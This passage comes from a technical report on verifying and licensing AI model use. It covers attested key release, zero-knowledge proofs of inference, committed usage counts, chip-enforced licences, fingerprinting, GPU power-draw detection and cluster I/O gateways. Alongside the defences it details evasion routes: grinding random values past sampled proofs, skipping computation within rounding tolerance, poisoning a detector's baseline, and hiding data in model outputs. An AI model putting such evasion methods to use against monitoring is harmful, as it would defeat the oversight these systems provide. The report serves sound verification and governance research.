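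Anybody who controls the keys that chip makers use to certify genuine chips can make an ordinary computer look like a protected one. A server with an Intel processor and Nvidia GPUs therefore depends on both companies. They are at least independent of the bank, but if an AI Factory used AWS's Trainium chips, AWS would be certifying its own equipment. A Chinese developer might still object that Intel and Nvidia are subject to American law.

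The firmware is the low-level software that enforces the isolation. A serious flaw in it can expose the weights even if every signature is valid, so the broker needs current information about which versions are safe.

Siddique points out that an approved program with an export function still has that function after attestation. Someone competent therefore has to review each version of the program before its measurement goes on the approved list.

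On the B300 servers that Yin and Wang tested, software on the host machine controls how data travels between the GPUs. The protected software can check the GPUs and confirm that the connections between them work, but it cannot verify the host's software or its routing tables. If the licensee runs the host, the developer has to trust the licensee about both. A model that fits on one GPU avoids this problem, but frontier models are generally too large.

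Researchers have demonstrated attacks on confidential computing that rely on physical access to the hardware. As Pogorelec explains, a valid signature cannot show whether it came from an authorised chip or from an attacker who had already extracted that chip's key. OPAQUE refers readers to the research on such attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

Who holds the server matters more here than in the usual cloud arrangement. A cloud company employs guards, gains little by stealing one tenant's data, and would risk its reputation and thousands of other customers. A licensee that owns its server may have the machine to itself for a year and may have a strong motive to steal the weights. It needs to succeed only once, because a decrypted copy keeps working after a missed renewal or a withdrawn token. With an extracted signing key, the licensee could also get the keys to later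 models from the broker, until somebody noticed and the chip maker revoked the certificate.

The available accounts disagree about whether the newest GPUs encrypt their memory. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted there, while Yin and Wang describe the memory as protected by access controls but not encrypted. The difference matters most when the likely attacker has physical access to the server.

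A developer can reduce the risk by having a third party run the machines, as AWS does in its AI Factories, or by releasing keys only to listed chips at sites it can inspect. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) proposes adding a safeguard to the model, so that a copy taken off the protected hardware would not work properly without authorisation. Attested key release is probably strong enough for a regulated bank bound by a contract, but a developer should be much more reluctant to rely on it when the customer is a hostile state that owns the building, the server and a well-equipped laboratory.

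## Proving which model produced an answer without showing its weights

With attested key release, a client of the Istanbul bank has to trust the companies that certify the chips. A proof of inference establishes which model produced an answer without requiring that trust. The operator sends the proof with the answer, and the client checks the proof by arithmetic on an ordinary computer, without seeing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes using such proofs to catch a routing service that swaps in a cheaper model, or an attacker who alters the answer in transit. It adds that the proofs might help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

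The answers themselves reveal much less. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their quantised versions. Accuracy stayed close to 50%, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name is also unreliable, because a provider can secretly instruct it to give a different one.

### What the prover claims

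A model consists of an architecture A, which is the sequence of operations, and the weights W. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, C = Com(W, r), where r is a random number. For an input x and an output y, the statement has three parts:

- Public: A, C, x and y.
- Private: W and r.
- Claim: the prover knows W and r such that Com(W, r) = C and A(W, x) = y.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes existing systems in nearly these terms. The prover has to show that it knows W because, in theory, many sets of weights could match the same commitment. In the earlier toy example, the commitment 3 could stand for either three licences or none.

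The commitment C serves the same purpose as the weight digest but is better suited to proofs. Hashing hundreds of gigabytes with SHA-256 inside a proof would take a lot of computation, so these systems use commitments that the prover can open a small piece at a time. A developer could register C on the ledger as the licence type. The random number in C would prevent anyone with a leaked weight file from matching the file to the ledger entry, so the type would need no separate salt.

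The statement also has to fix any random choices, since models usually pick each token (a word or part of a word) partly by chance. A system can require the model always to pick the likeliest token, or to use an agreed random seed. In *FlashProve-Next*, a 2026 system described below, the provider commits to a secret key that generates the random numbers, so it can't switch keys between requests. But the provider also adds its own random value to each request, and the design does not stop it from trying several values until it gets an answer it prefers.

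### Checking a matrix product

Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, which consists of many sums of products. Take a single sum with weights 2 and 1 and inputs 1 and 5. The prover claims that 2 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 7. A real model performs billions of such multiplications, and the checker may not see the weights. The sumcheck protocol, which several of these systems use, replaces the whole calculation with a test at one random point:

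1. The prover draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The weights give w(t) = 2 − t, which is 2 at t = 0 and 1 at t = 1. The inputs give v(t) = 1 + 4t, which is 1 at t = 0 and 5 at t = 1.
2. The prover multiplies the lines and sends the result, g(t) = 2 + 7t − 4t².
3. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 5 = 7, as claimed.
4. The checker picks a random t, say 3, and calculates g(3) = −13.
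5. The prover opens its commitments at that point to show that w(3) = −1 and v(3) = 13. Their product is also −13.

A prover who claimed 8 would have to send a different curve in step 2, and two different curves of this kind meet in at most two points. Real systems pick t from a range so large that a false curve has almost no chance of passing. Longer lists take more rounds. Each round halves the list, so a list of 16.8 million numbers takes 24 rounds.

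Step 5 reveals one number that depends on the weights. One such number does little harm, but many together can expose the weights. *Sable* (2026) describes a proof system for open-weight models that leaves these numbers visible, and calculates that a system of this kind would leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs. At one proof per request, a busy site could reach that total within a day. Systems for secret weights therefore hide these numbers with fresh random masks in every proof.

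### Checking the steps between the products

Between the matrix products, a model applies functions such as exponentials and square roots, which are hard to express as sums and products. The usual solution is a public table of inputs and outputs. The prover shows that every input-output pair it used is a row of the table, without revealing which rows.

Suppose the table contains the entries 3, 4 and 5, and the prover used 3, 5 and 3. It commits to those values and to how often it used each table entry: twice, never and once. The checker picks a random number, say 10, and both sides of this equation have to agree:

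1/(10 − 3) + 1/(10 − 5) + 1/(10 − 3) = 2/(10 − 3) + 0/(10 − 4) + 1/(10 − 5)

The left side has one fraction for each value used, and the right side has one for each table entry. If the prover had used 6, the left side would contain a fraction that nothing on the right could match, except by a very unlikely coincidence.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) replaces the exact functions with tables of 65,536 rows. This changed three models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, by less than 0.0001. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the checker recalculates each public table, so the prover cannot insert a false row.

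Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the proof has to connect the layers. NanoZK commits to the values at every layer boundary and proves each layer separately, so several machines can work on different layers at the same time.

These methods work with whole numbers, whereas processors run models in floating-point arithmetic, rounding at every step. Most systems therefore prove the result of an integer copy of the model, which sometimes gives a different answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that one such system's integer copy chose the same next token as the full-precision model only about 85% of the time. When the two disagree, a provider that honestly ran the full-precision model cannot prove the answer it sent.

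Song instead checks whether the operations of the real run stay within a permitted rounding error. In tests on five models, the method rejected none of about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks. But in an earlier test, a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, caused rounding errors of up to 39 times the limit in honestly computed results. A licensed site would have to change that setting, which reduced speed by 1% to 3% in Song's tests.

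### Hiding the question and the answer

A bank could not publish the basic statement, because it contains the input x and the output y. The prover can replace both with commitments and prove that the hidden input leads to the hidden output. The bank can open the commitments for the client who asked the question, while everyone else sees only two short values.

NanoZK can already hide the prompt from an auditor in this way. Wang's privacy argument assumes that the prompt is hard to predict, so a bank that repeatedly sends a standard question would need to mix a random number into each commitment.

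The prover still sees the prompt. Wang suggests adding encrypted computation if the prover must not read it. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that hides the client's data from the server and lets the client verify the result, but it is for models whose weights are public.

The prover needs both the decrypted weights, which the bank must not have, and the prompts, which the developer must not see. Only the protected software at the Istanbul site has both, so it would have to make the proofs there, using processors that could otherwise answer requests.

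Failing to produce a proof can also leak information. Song calculates that if rounding made about one honest response in a million impossible to prove, an attacker who sent a million requests could learn something about the model's hidden values. This is one reason to design the rounding limits so that honest runs always pass.

### From GPT-2 to 400 billion parameters

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 GPU to make a proof for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Such a proof is around 200 kB, according to Gong and colleagues. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the much smaller GPT-2, for which Song gives a proving time of 21.8 seconds.

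The 2026 systems that hide the weights differ enormously in scale:

| System | What the proof covers | Hardware | Time to make the proof | Proof size and checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoZK | One layer, 128 numbers wide | One Intel processor | 94 seconds | 5.7 kB; about 2 seconds |
| FlashProve | A model with 400 billion parameters | Compared with a server with eight H100 GPUs | 70–95 times the normal processing of the prompt | 18.8 MB |
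| FlashProve-Next, 315 samples | Qwen3-0.6B | One RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | 65 minutes | 150 MB; 12 seconds |
| FlashProve-Next, 153 samples | Qwen3-0.6B | One RTX 6000D | 9.5 minutes | 8.4 MB; 11 seconds |
| FlashProve-Next, 6 samples | Qwen3-4B | One RTX 6000D | 4.5 minutes | 8.4 MB; 7 seconds |

NanoZK is the furthest from frontier scale. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, while the smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with a width of 768. Wang projects that a proof for that version would take about 14 minutes on one GPU, or two minutes on 12. That version has 124 million parameters, and the model FlashProve handles has about 3,000 times as many.

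Researchers at Anthropic and several universities and companies released FlashProve as open-source software in November 2026. It works on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Leading developers do not publish the sizes of their closed models, but 400 billion parameters is large enough that size no longer looks like the main obstacle.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. A prompt that takes one GPU-second to process would therefore need over a minute of GPU time for its proof. Attestation has a far smaller overhead and reduces a well-configured site's throughput by a few per cent.

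FlashProve has other gaps. The proof covers an integer version of a model with 4-bit weights, and it reveals the architecture, which closed developers usually keep secret. *Sable* reports that the protocol has been proved correct in the proof checker Lean, but that the programs that carry it out have only been tested.

FlashProve-Next is by Song, an independent researcher, rather than the FlashProve team. It aims to hide more than FlashProve does, including hidden instructions, the model's private reasoning and most details of the architecture. Song has proved complete answers only for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The test on a model with 4 billion parameters used six samples, far too few for the full guarantee. The faster version took about 100 times as long as ordinary inference, and Song has not yet fully proved that it hides everything it should.

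Checking a complete answer took about 11 seconds. The paper also gives a checking time of 10 milliseconds, but this applies to a small test circuit with 64 rows.

Before proving which model produced any answer, the developer has to prove once that the committed numbers match the weights it deploys. This setup proof took about an hour for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. If the time grew in proportion to size, a 400-billion-parameter model would need about a month on the same GPU, though the developer could divide the work among many GPUs. The Oslo site's fine-tuned model would need its own commitment and setup proof.

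### Proofs for models with public weights

Public weights remove the need for masking, but so far they have not made proofs fast or small. *Sable* reports that FlashProve handles a model about 12 times as large as Sable's and produces proofs faster and 6 to 27 times smaller, although with shorter texts. Those ratios imply that Sable's proofs would be roughly 110 to 510 MB.

Other large results cover only part of the computation. Song describes a sampled system by Lim and Yong that proved 5 of the 163 blocks of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in 21 minutes. FlashProve-Next includes a test on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in which the proof took 1.5 seconds to produce and 23 milliseconds to check. That test reveals the relevant weights to the checker and does not connect the calculation to the answer the user received, so it is of little use for estimating the time and computation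 a full proof would need.

Results with public weights are useful for weight licensing mainly as tests of speed. They would help someone who pays a remote company to run an open-weight model, but a developer could not use them to keep its weights secret.

### How many samples are enough

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) call the overhead of existing proof systems prohibitive. FlashProve-Next reduces this overhead by proving only a random part of the work. The provider first commits to the intermediate results of the whole run, and a random draw then decides which parts it must prove. A part that takes twice as much computation is twice as likely to be drawn.

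If a share σ of the work is wrong, one random check misses the errors with probability 1 − σ, and k independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ.

If half the work is wrong, 20 random checks miss every error about once in a million attempts. That is enough if an outsider picks the checks once. But in the version that anyone can verify later, a hash of the provider's own commitment determines what is checked, so a dishonest provider can keep changing a random number in the commitment and rehashing it until the checks miss every error. If a share σ of the work is wrong and there are k checks, the provider succeeds within Q attempts with a probability of at most Q × (1 − σ)ᵏ.

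Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service and wants the total chance of accepting a false proof to be at most 2⁻⁴⁰. Half of that allowance, 2⁻⁴¹, is for sampling errors. The number of checks therefore has to satisfy:

2⁶⁴ × (1 − σ)ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴¹, or (1 − σ)ᵏ ≤ 2⁻¹⁰⁵

At σ = 0.5, each check halves the provider's chance, so it takes 105 checks. At σ = 0.1, each check multiplies the chance by 0.9, so it takes 105 × ln 2 / (−ln 0.9) = 690.8 checks, which rounds up to 691.

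FlashProve-Next applies the rule separately to three pools: processing the input, computing the answer, and choosing each token. For a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, generating the answer takes only about 5% of the computation. With a single pool, a provider could generate the entire answer using a model that needs less computation and stay far below the threshold.

Three pools need 315 samples at σ = 0.5 and 2,073 at σ = 0.1, so the proof takes about 6.6 times as much work at the lower σ. If the client or an auditor supplies the random number for the draw, 51 samples per pool (153 in total) are enough for a weaker guarantee. They must record the provider's commitment before revealing the number. A transparency log could show that the commitment came first.

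### Cheating below the threshold

A single wrong sample makes the proof fail, so if 40% of the work is wrong, 105 checks miss it only about once in 2 × 10²³ attempts. Song therefore overstates the risk in warning that, with σ = 0.5, a provider may skip just under half of the computation in a pool, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still be accepted every time. However, the theorem itself guarantees nothing below that threshold.

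Smaller cheats can escape detection. If 10% is wrong, about one attempt in 64,000 succeeds, and a computer can make that many attempts quickly. If 1% is wrong, about 35% of attempts succeed, so the provider needs only about three.

This hardly matters to a client worried about overcharging, because a provider saves little by skipping 1% of the work. Song argues that the kinds of cheating worth attempting affect much more of the computation. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes all of it wrong, and quantising the weights affects at least 68% of it. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, the system rejected all 13 kinds of cheating that Song tried, including 4-bit weights and an altered hidden instruction.

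A client worried about tampering has reason to be more cautious. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee, but changing one word can turn a loan approval into a refusal.

A provider can also skip some computation without exceeding the permitted rounding error. Models give most earlier words in a long text very little weight, so leaving them out barely changes the result. In an upper-bound test with texts of about 32,000 tokens, Song found that a provider could skip 52–55% of the computation this way without detection. Recording one more value at each step reduced this to 33–37%.

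A site can also save money by proving only some of its answers. If an auditor picks 1% of answers at random after the site has committed to them all, the auditor has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing every bad answer if the site cheated on 1,000, and a 90% chance if it cheated on ten. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* similarly proposes checking data centres by randomly sampling records that the operator has already committed to. Its preferred method is to examine the samples on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature.

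### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows only that an answer came from the model the provider committed to. Anyone can commit to a bad model, a stolen one or one that no regulator has approved, and then produce valid proofs about its answers. A developer's signature or a ledger entry must therefore link the commitment C to the licensed model.

A commitment can also support a safety test. In zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to its model before an auditor chooses the test questions, for example dangerous requests that the model should refuse. The developer therefore cannot adapt the model to the questions, and it proves the model's score without showing the weights. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. These times cover the main operations, not a complete proof.

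The evaluator could then attach its quality token to C instead of to a file that the developer had to hand over. The result would cover only the chosen questions, so a model could pass and still behave badly on others.

A proof also does not identify the machine that ran the model. Song describes it as showing possession of a valid computation, whichever GPU performed it. If the Recife site kept a decrypted copy of the weights and the secret values behind the commitment after its licence ended, it could still give clients valid proofs. A client who needs to know where the model ran would also need an attestation from the licensed site's hardware. Clients cannot check a run this way if nobody makes a proof for it.

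Gong and colleagues found that a valid proof of inference does not establish how much computation the prover did. This matters if a regulator wants an operator to account for all the computation on its chips. The regulator might estimate that computation from the declared model size and the number of tokens in the proofs, using the usual figure of about two operations per active parameter for each token. If the operator did much less computation than this, the records would show chips as busy when they were free. The operator could then use those chips for an unlicensed training run, and every proof it submitted would still be valid. The regulator would therefore need a separate measurement of computation, taken from the chips or their power supply.

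## Counting licensed use and detecting use that was never recorded

The Istanbul licence limits the bank to a million requests a day. A proof of inference can show which model answered a request, but not how many requests there were. Somebody has to count them, and someone other than the counter has to check whether any were left out.

### One token per response or one total per hour

A site can record its use of a model on a confidential ledger by buying use tokens in advance and sending one to a receive-only account each time the model responds. Because the ledger prevents double spending, a site that bought 10,000 tokens can record at most 10,000 responses.

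Alternatively, the site can keep its own count and post a commitment to the total every hour. It pays afterwards and must prove that the hidden total stays within the licence.

The parts system allows a mixture of the two, because it hides the amount in every transfer. A site that answered 410 requests in an hour could send 410 tokens in a single transaction, which would look the same to outsiders as a transfer of one token. The site would still pay in advance but would not need a ledger entry for every response.

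Hourly commitments use the general form of Pedersen's scheme:

C = gᵛhʳ

Here v is the hidden count, r is a random number, and g and h are two public numbers. Multiplying two commitments adds the hidden counts:

gᵛhʳ × gʷhˢ = gᵛ⁺ʷhʳ⁺ˢ

Suppose a site gives 410, 380 and 450 responses in three successive hours, and its licence allows 1,500 in that time. The earlier toy version used g = 2, h = 3 and remainders on division by 23. These counts need a larger divisor, such as 3,023. With the random numbers 5, 9 and 6, the site posts three commitments:

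- 410 responses: 2⁴¹⁰ × 3⁵ leaves 777.
- 380 responses: 2³⁸⁰ × 3⁹ leaves 2,668.
- 450 responses: 2⁴⁵⁰ × 3⁶ leaves 2,304.

Anyone can multiply the three commitments. The product leaves a remainder of 1,450, which is a commitment to the total of 1,240 responses with r = 20. Anyone can also calculate a commitment to the unused allowance. The cap of 1,500 responses, encoded as 2¹⁵⁰⁰, leaves a remainder of 1,820. Since 1,273 × 1,450 leaves the same remainder, 1,273 is a commitment to the 1,500 − 1,240 = 260 unused responses.

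The site must then use a range proof to show that this hidden number is not negative. It writes 260 in binary as 100000100 and commits to each of the nine digits. It proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the number hidden in 1,273, without revealing which digits are 0 and which are 1. Nine binary digits can only represent numbers from 0 to 511. If the site had given 1,600 responses, the unused allowance would be −100, which no nine digits could represent. Real systems use around 64 digits, which is enough for any realistic count.

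Each hourly count needs a range proof as well, so that the site cannot cancel out real responses with a negative count.

A developer that charges by volume needs the exact monthly total. The site can multiply the month's commitments and open only the product by revealing the total and the sum of the random numbers. The developer can then send an invoice without learning the hourly figures.

### The load on the ledger

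Suppose 10,000 licensed sites together give a billion responses a day. At the 5 kB per transaction that Engelmann and colleagues assume, the load depends almost entirely on how often the sites post:

| Method | Entries a day | Entries a second | Storage a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transaction per response | 1 billion | 11,600 | 5 TB |
| One transaction per 1,000 responses | 1 million | 12 | 5 GB |
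| Hourly total from each site | 240,000 | 3 | 1.2 GB |
| Daily total from each site | 10,000 | 0.1 | 50 MB |

With one transaction per response, anyone checking the whole ledger would need about 20 servers like the one in the parts experiment, which verified 591 transactions a second. They would also need more servers for busy hours and 1.8 petabytes (PB) of new storage a year. With hourly totals, one such server would be idle more than 99% of the time.

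Spending a token for each response is therefore a poor use of a ledger. Spending one makes more sense for rare and expensive events, such as a fine-tuning run or the start of a month-long lease.

### What the timing of entries gives away

Commitments hide how much a site used the model, but everyone can see when each entry arrived. If each response had its own transaction, the public could track total demand by the second. Hiding the sender among other possible senders gives less protection if only a few organisations use the ledger.

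Hourly totals reveal much less, provided that every site posts every hour, even when it has had no requests. If a site posted only after hours with requests, the gaps would show when its staff were working. A commitment to zero looks like any other because each commitment uses a new random number.

A fixed schedule delays the information. If a faulty program at the site starts sending thousands of requests a minute, the next total may be almost an hour away. Anyone who sees a missing entry can also infer that a site has had an outage or closed. If only licensed sites post on the hour, a competitor can count the sites. To hide the number, the developer would have to add entries for sites that do not exist.

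Batching can hide the number of sites. A collector could multiply the commitments from 100 sites and post only the product, without seeing any site's count. This would also cut the ledger's load to a hundredth. However, the ledger would not show whether each site kept to its own limit, so the sites would have to send their range proofs to the developer privately.

If someone needs readable figures, a site can add noise to them. Vinjam and Narukulla propose this for usage statistics from customers' machines. Each machine adds random noise to its figures before sending them, and a local collector waits for at least 1,000 reports before forwarding them. The noise follows a Laplace distribution whose scale is the largest change the site wants to hide divided by a privacy parameter, ε.

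For example, a site might want to hide any change of up to 100 responses an hour, with ε = 1. The typical error would be about 141 responses in an hourly count and 3,800 in a 30-day total. If the site averaged 413 responses an hour, the 30-day error would be just over 1%. More frequent reports make the noise easier to average away, so Vinjam and Narukulla's software tracks the privacy lost and stops sending reports at a set limit.

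An error of 1% is fine for published statistics, but few customers would accept it on an invoice. The same error could make a site close to its limit appear to have exceeded it. Commitments are better for billing and for enforcing limits because they hide the exact count without changing it.

### Who produces the count

A range proof shows that 410 is a permitted number, but not that the site gave 410 responses. Commercial software usually relies on the seller's code for the count. Microsoft's *Metered billing for Azure Containers using the commercial marketplace metering service* gives the example of a seller whose application tracks usage during the month and reports it at the end. Microsoft's *Install and run containers* requires document-analysis models that customers run on their own machines to have a connection for sending billing data to Azure.

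*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) studies how developers could distribute model weights and still control their use. It points out that a customer with full access to the weights can find a simple permission check in the surrounding program and delete it. The same customer could just as easily alter or delete a usage counter.

Attested key release makes unrecorded use much harder, because the weights stay inside approved software. The developer can approve only software that counts every response and signs the total. The software also needs the tamper-resistant counter that protects stored licences, or the bank could reset the count to zero after 900,000 requests.

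Vinjam and Narukulla go further and propose a signed record for every answer, containing the time, hashes of the question and the answer, the digest of the weights and the device's identity. The software links each record to the one before it with a hash, so removing a record from the middle breaks the chain. An operator could still cut records off the end, but posting the latest hash with each hourly total would expose this.

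The parties also have to agree on what to count. A one-line reply and a 50-page analysis are both one response, so a developer may prefer to charge by the text token. A regulator may care more about computation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate it for each customer from allocation logs and billing records:

Operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

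Eight chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, running at 40% utilisation for an hour, perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. An auditor can check the hours and the number of chips against invoices, but has to get the utilisation figure from monitoring software or from the chips themselves.

### Licences that the chip enforces

An operator would find it harder to falsify a count kept by the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes chip-enforced licensing that consists of a licence, a meter and a throttle.

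The licence is a signed file that states the permitted amount of work. The chip stores the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can change, so it can reject a forgery. The file also names one particular chip and has a number that goes up with each new licence. The chip stores the latest number and rejects older licences. This prevents double use without a ledger, because each licence works on only one chip.

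The meter could measure several things:

| Quantity measured | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Use of the arithmetic units | Matrix multiplication |
| Transfers to and from memory | Movement of weights, intermediate results and training data |
| Traffic between chips | Training or inference spread over several chips |
| Traffic to the host computer | Saved copies of a model in training, batches of training data |
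| Energy or clock cycles | How heavily the hardware is used |

James Petrie, a co-author of the report, favours counting clock cycles because they are fairly easy to track and relatively hard to tamper with. A licence for 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles would last a chip running at 1.5 GHz about 30 days. Measuring several quantities at once would make tampering easier to notice, since the readings should agree.

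The throttle can restrict a single ability, such as memory transfers, instead of the whole chip. An operator might attack the throttle rather than the meter, perhaps while the power is off. Smaller licences would limit what a thief could do with a stolen chip, but honest operators would have to renew them more often.

None of these meters counts responses, but a meter reading can show that a count is implausible. If a model has 20 billion active parameters and each answer is 500 text tokens long, the 1,240 responses in the earlier example would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, not counting the prompts. This uses the common estimate of two operations per active parameter for each token. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second could do this in about 25 seconds. Inference often runs far below the peak, but even at 5% the chip would need only about eight minutes. If its meter showed three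 hours of heavy arithmetic, the site would need to explain the difference.

Intel has sold processors with some of these features. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* describes Intel On Demand, under which customers paid to activate accelerators built into Xeon server processors. They could pay once or according to use. According to Linux kernel documentation, the owner loaded an activation file, the processor checked it against a previously stored certificate, and a full restart switched the feature on. Software could also read a meter certificate from the processor.

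Critics of Intel On Demand objected to paying twice for hardware already in the machine, and Tom's Hardware doubts that the programme was ever widely adopted. Intel archived the supporting code in November 2025 and has removed most of the documents from its website. The programme is good evidence that commercial processors can check licences and meter use, but it locked only optional features. An AI chip licence would restrict the chip's main function, so operators would have a stronger reason to break it and buyers a stronger reason to object.

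### Use that never reaches the ledger

Even with an accurate meter, the ledger can show that the recorded use was licensed but not that all use was recorded.

Baskaran and colleagues concede the same about Aegon, their ledger for web content. In one of their examples, a company fetches a page under a licence and leaves a perfect record, but also copies the text into a separate training system that reports nothing.

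The proposal would deal with unrecorded use through contractual audit rights and a search for statistical anomalies. It compares this approach to the payment-card industry's security standard, which relies on audits and penalties because cryptography cannot block every way around the system. The approach is reasonable for a bank with a contract and a reputation to lose, but it does nothing about someone who has stolen the weights.

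### Testing a service with secret questions

Cheng and colleagues have a more direct way to catch unrecorded use. Their system, OML 1.0, plants fingerprints in the weights:

1. The developer fine-tunes the model so that certain secret questions produce certain secret answers.
2. A company that wants to host the model signs a licence and puts up collateral. It must ask a platform for permission for each request, and the platform logs the permission.
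3. Independent testers send the secret questions to the host's public service, as if they were ordinary customers.
4. If the service gives a secret answer and the platform has no matching permission, the host loses its collateral.

*Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) describes the same arrangement. Its testers look for the permission first and, only if it is missing, check whether the licensed model produced the answer.

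The chance of catching a host follows the same formula as in a random audit. With 100 independent tests, a host that leaves 5% of its requests unrecorded has a 99.4% chance of being caught, and one that leaves 1% unrecorded has a 63% chance. Cheng and colleagues embedded about 1,000 fingerprints in a model with around 7 billion parameters and found almost no loss of accuracy. In models with up to 2,000 fingerprints, at least about half survived ordinary fine-tuning.

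The formula holds only if the host cannot recognise the tests. A host that recognised them would record those requests and hide the rest. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) argues that hosts can easily detect and block fixed pairs of questions and answers. It proposes watermarking all answers of a broad kind, such as every answer in French, so that testers can ask ordinary questions. Fixed pairs also run out, because a developer that presents one as evidence reveals it to the host.

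*DistDNA* (2026) studies how to identify models from their ordinary behaviour, without seeing the weights. It warns that similar answers alone do not prove that somebody copied weights or broke a licence. The real source may be a model missing from the comparison set. *DistDNA* recommends finding documents or evidence from the weights before acting on a match.

All of these methods require the tester to be able to query the model. They are suited to detecting a company that sells access to a stolen model over the internet. Only the Istanbul bank's staff can query its model, so the developer would need the bank's agreement to test it. The developer would probably never get to test a secret copy used by only a few people.

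### Accounting for the chips

Every copy of a model needs chips to run, so an inspector who knew where all the suitable chips were and what each was doing could find unrecorded use without querying the model.

Cloud companies already collect much of the necessary data. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that one provider's records do not cover its competitors or machines in customers' own buildings. Customers can also divide their work among several providers, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* predicts providers would have to share data. Licensed sites with their own machines would need a separate inventory.

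An inspector can check remotely that a listed chip is still in the right area. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes one method, in which a server at a known location sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, it must come from within 300 km of the server. The operator can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip's location less certain. The method fails if the operator extracts the chip's signing key and answers from another machine.

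A chip in the right place may still be doing undeclared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether an inspector could detect this from the electric current a GPU draws. A sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detector learned from examples of idle time and inference, but not model training, and flagged anything different.

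Kimpson then tried to hide training in five ways, including alternating it with inference. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of training and did worse against some tricks they had not seen. Kimpson reports that detection fell to 43% in one study and to 48–88% in another, though adding another test in the second study brought it back to at least 98%.

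The new method needs a recording that contains only permitted work. The inspector makes this recording on the operator's own chips, and the operator can secretly run training at the same time. In one test, Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed every window of one kind of hidden training and raised no alarms on permitted work. Testing the detector on ordinary training did not reveal the fault, because it still flagged over 99% of that training.

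The experiment used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, so it is weak evidence about a large cluster. It also tested whether training could be detected, whereas a site that undercounts its responses is hiding inference among other inference. The current might look the same in both cases, but Kimpson did not test this. The method would be more useful at the Oslo site, where the developer has to approve any fine-tuning.

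### Recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to monitor the cables instead of the chips. Hidden work is much less valuable if the operator cannot get the results out. They would put a gateway on every connection between the cluster and the outside world:

1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender can choose freely, such as port numbers, because they could carry a hidden message. Where it needs random values, the operator and the inspector generate them jointly, so neither can control them.
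2. It releases packets on a fixed schedule, which limits the use of timing as a code.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of this signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
4. The operator keeps the original data. The inspector later picks hashes at random, and the operator supplies the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and compares the results.

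The two sides can check each other's equipment through the splitters, so they don't have to agree on a processor that both trust. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

Cankaya and colleagues also estimate the storage needed for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 text tokens a second. If every token had a separate hash, the inspector would store 200 PB of hashes a year and the operator 1,260 PB of data. The disks for the operator's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. These estimates are deliberately high, and hashing longer stretches of text could greatly reduce the number of hashes.

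Hashing longer stretches of text also protects privacy better. A model chooses each token from about 200,000 possibilities, so an inspector with one hash per token could hash every possibility, compare the results, and recover the text. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens behind each hash, or hashing many packets together.

The largest remaining way to leak data is through the model's answers. Repeating the same computation can give slightly different results, so the inspector has to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a dishonest operator could hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token within this tolerance. With 200,000 GPUs at full output, this adds up to about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Inference that gives the same result every time would largely prevent this, and DeepSeek has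 released software for it.

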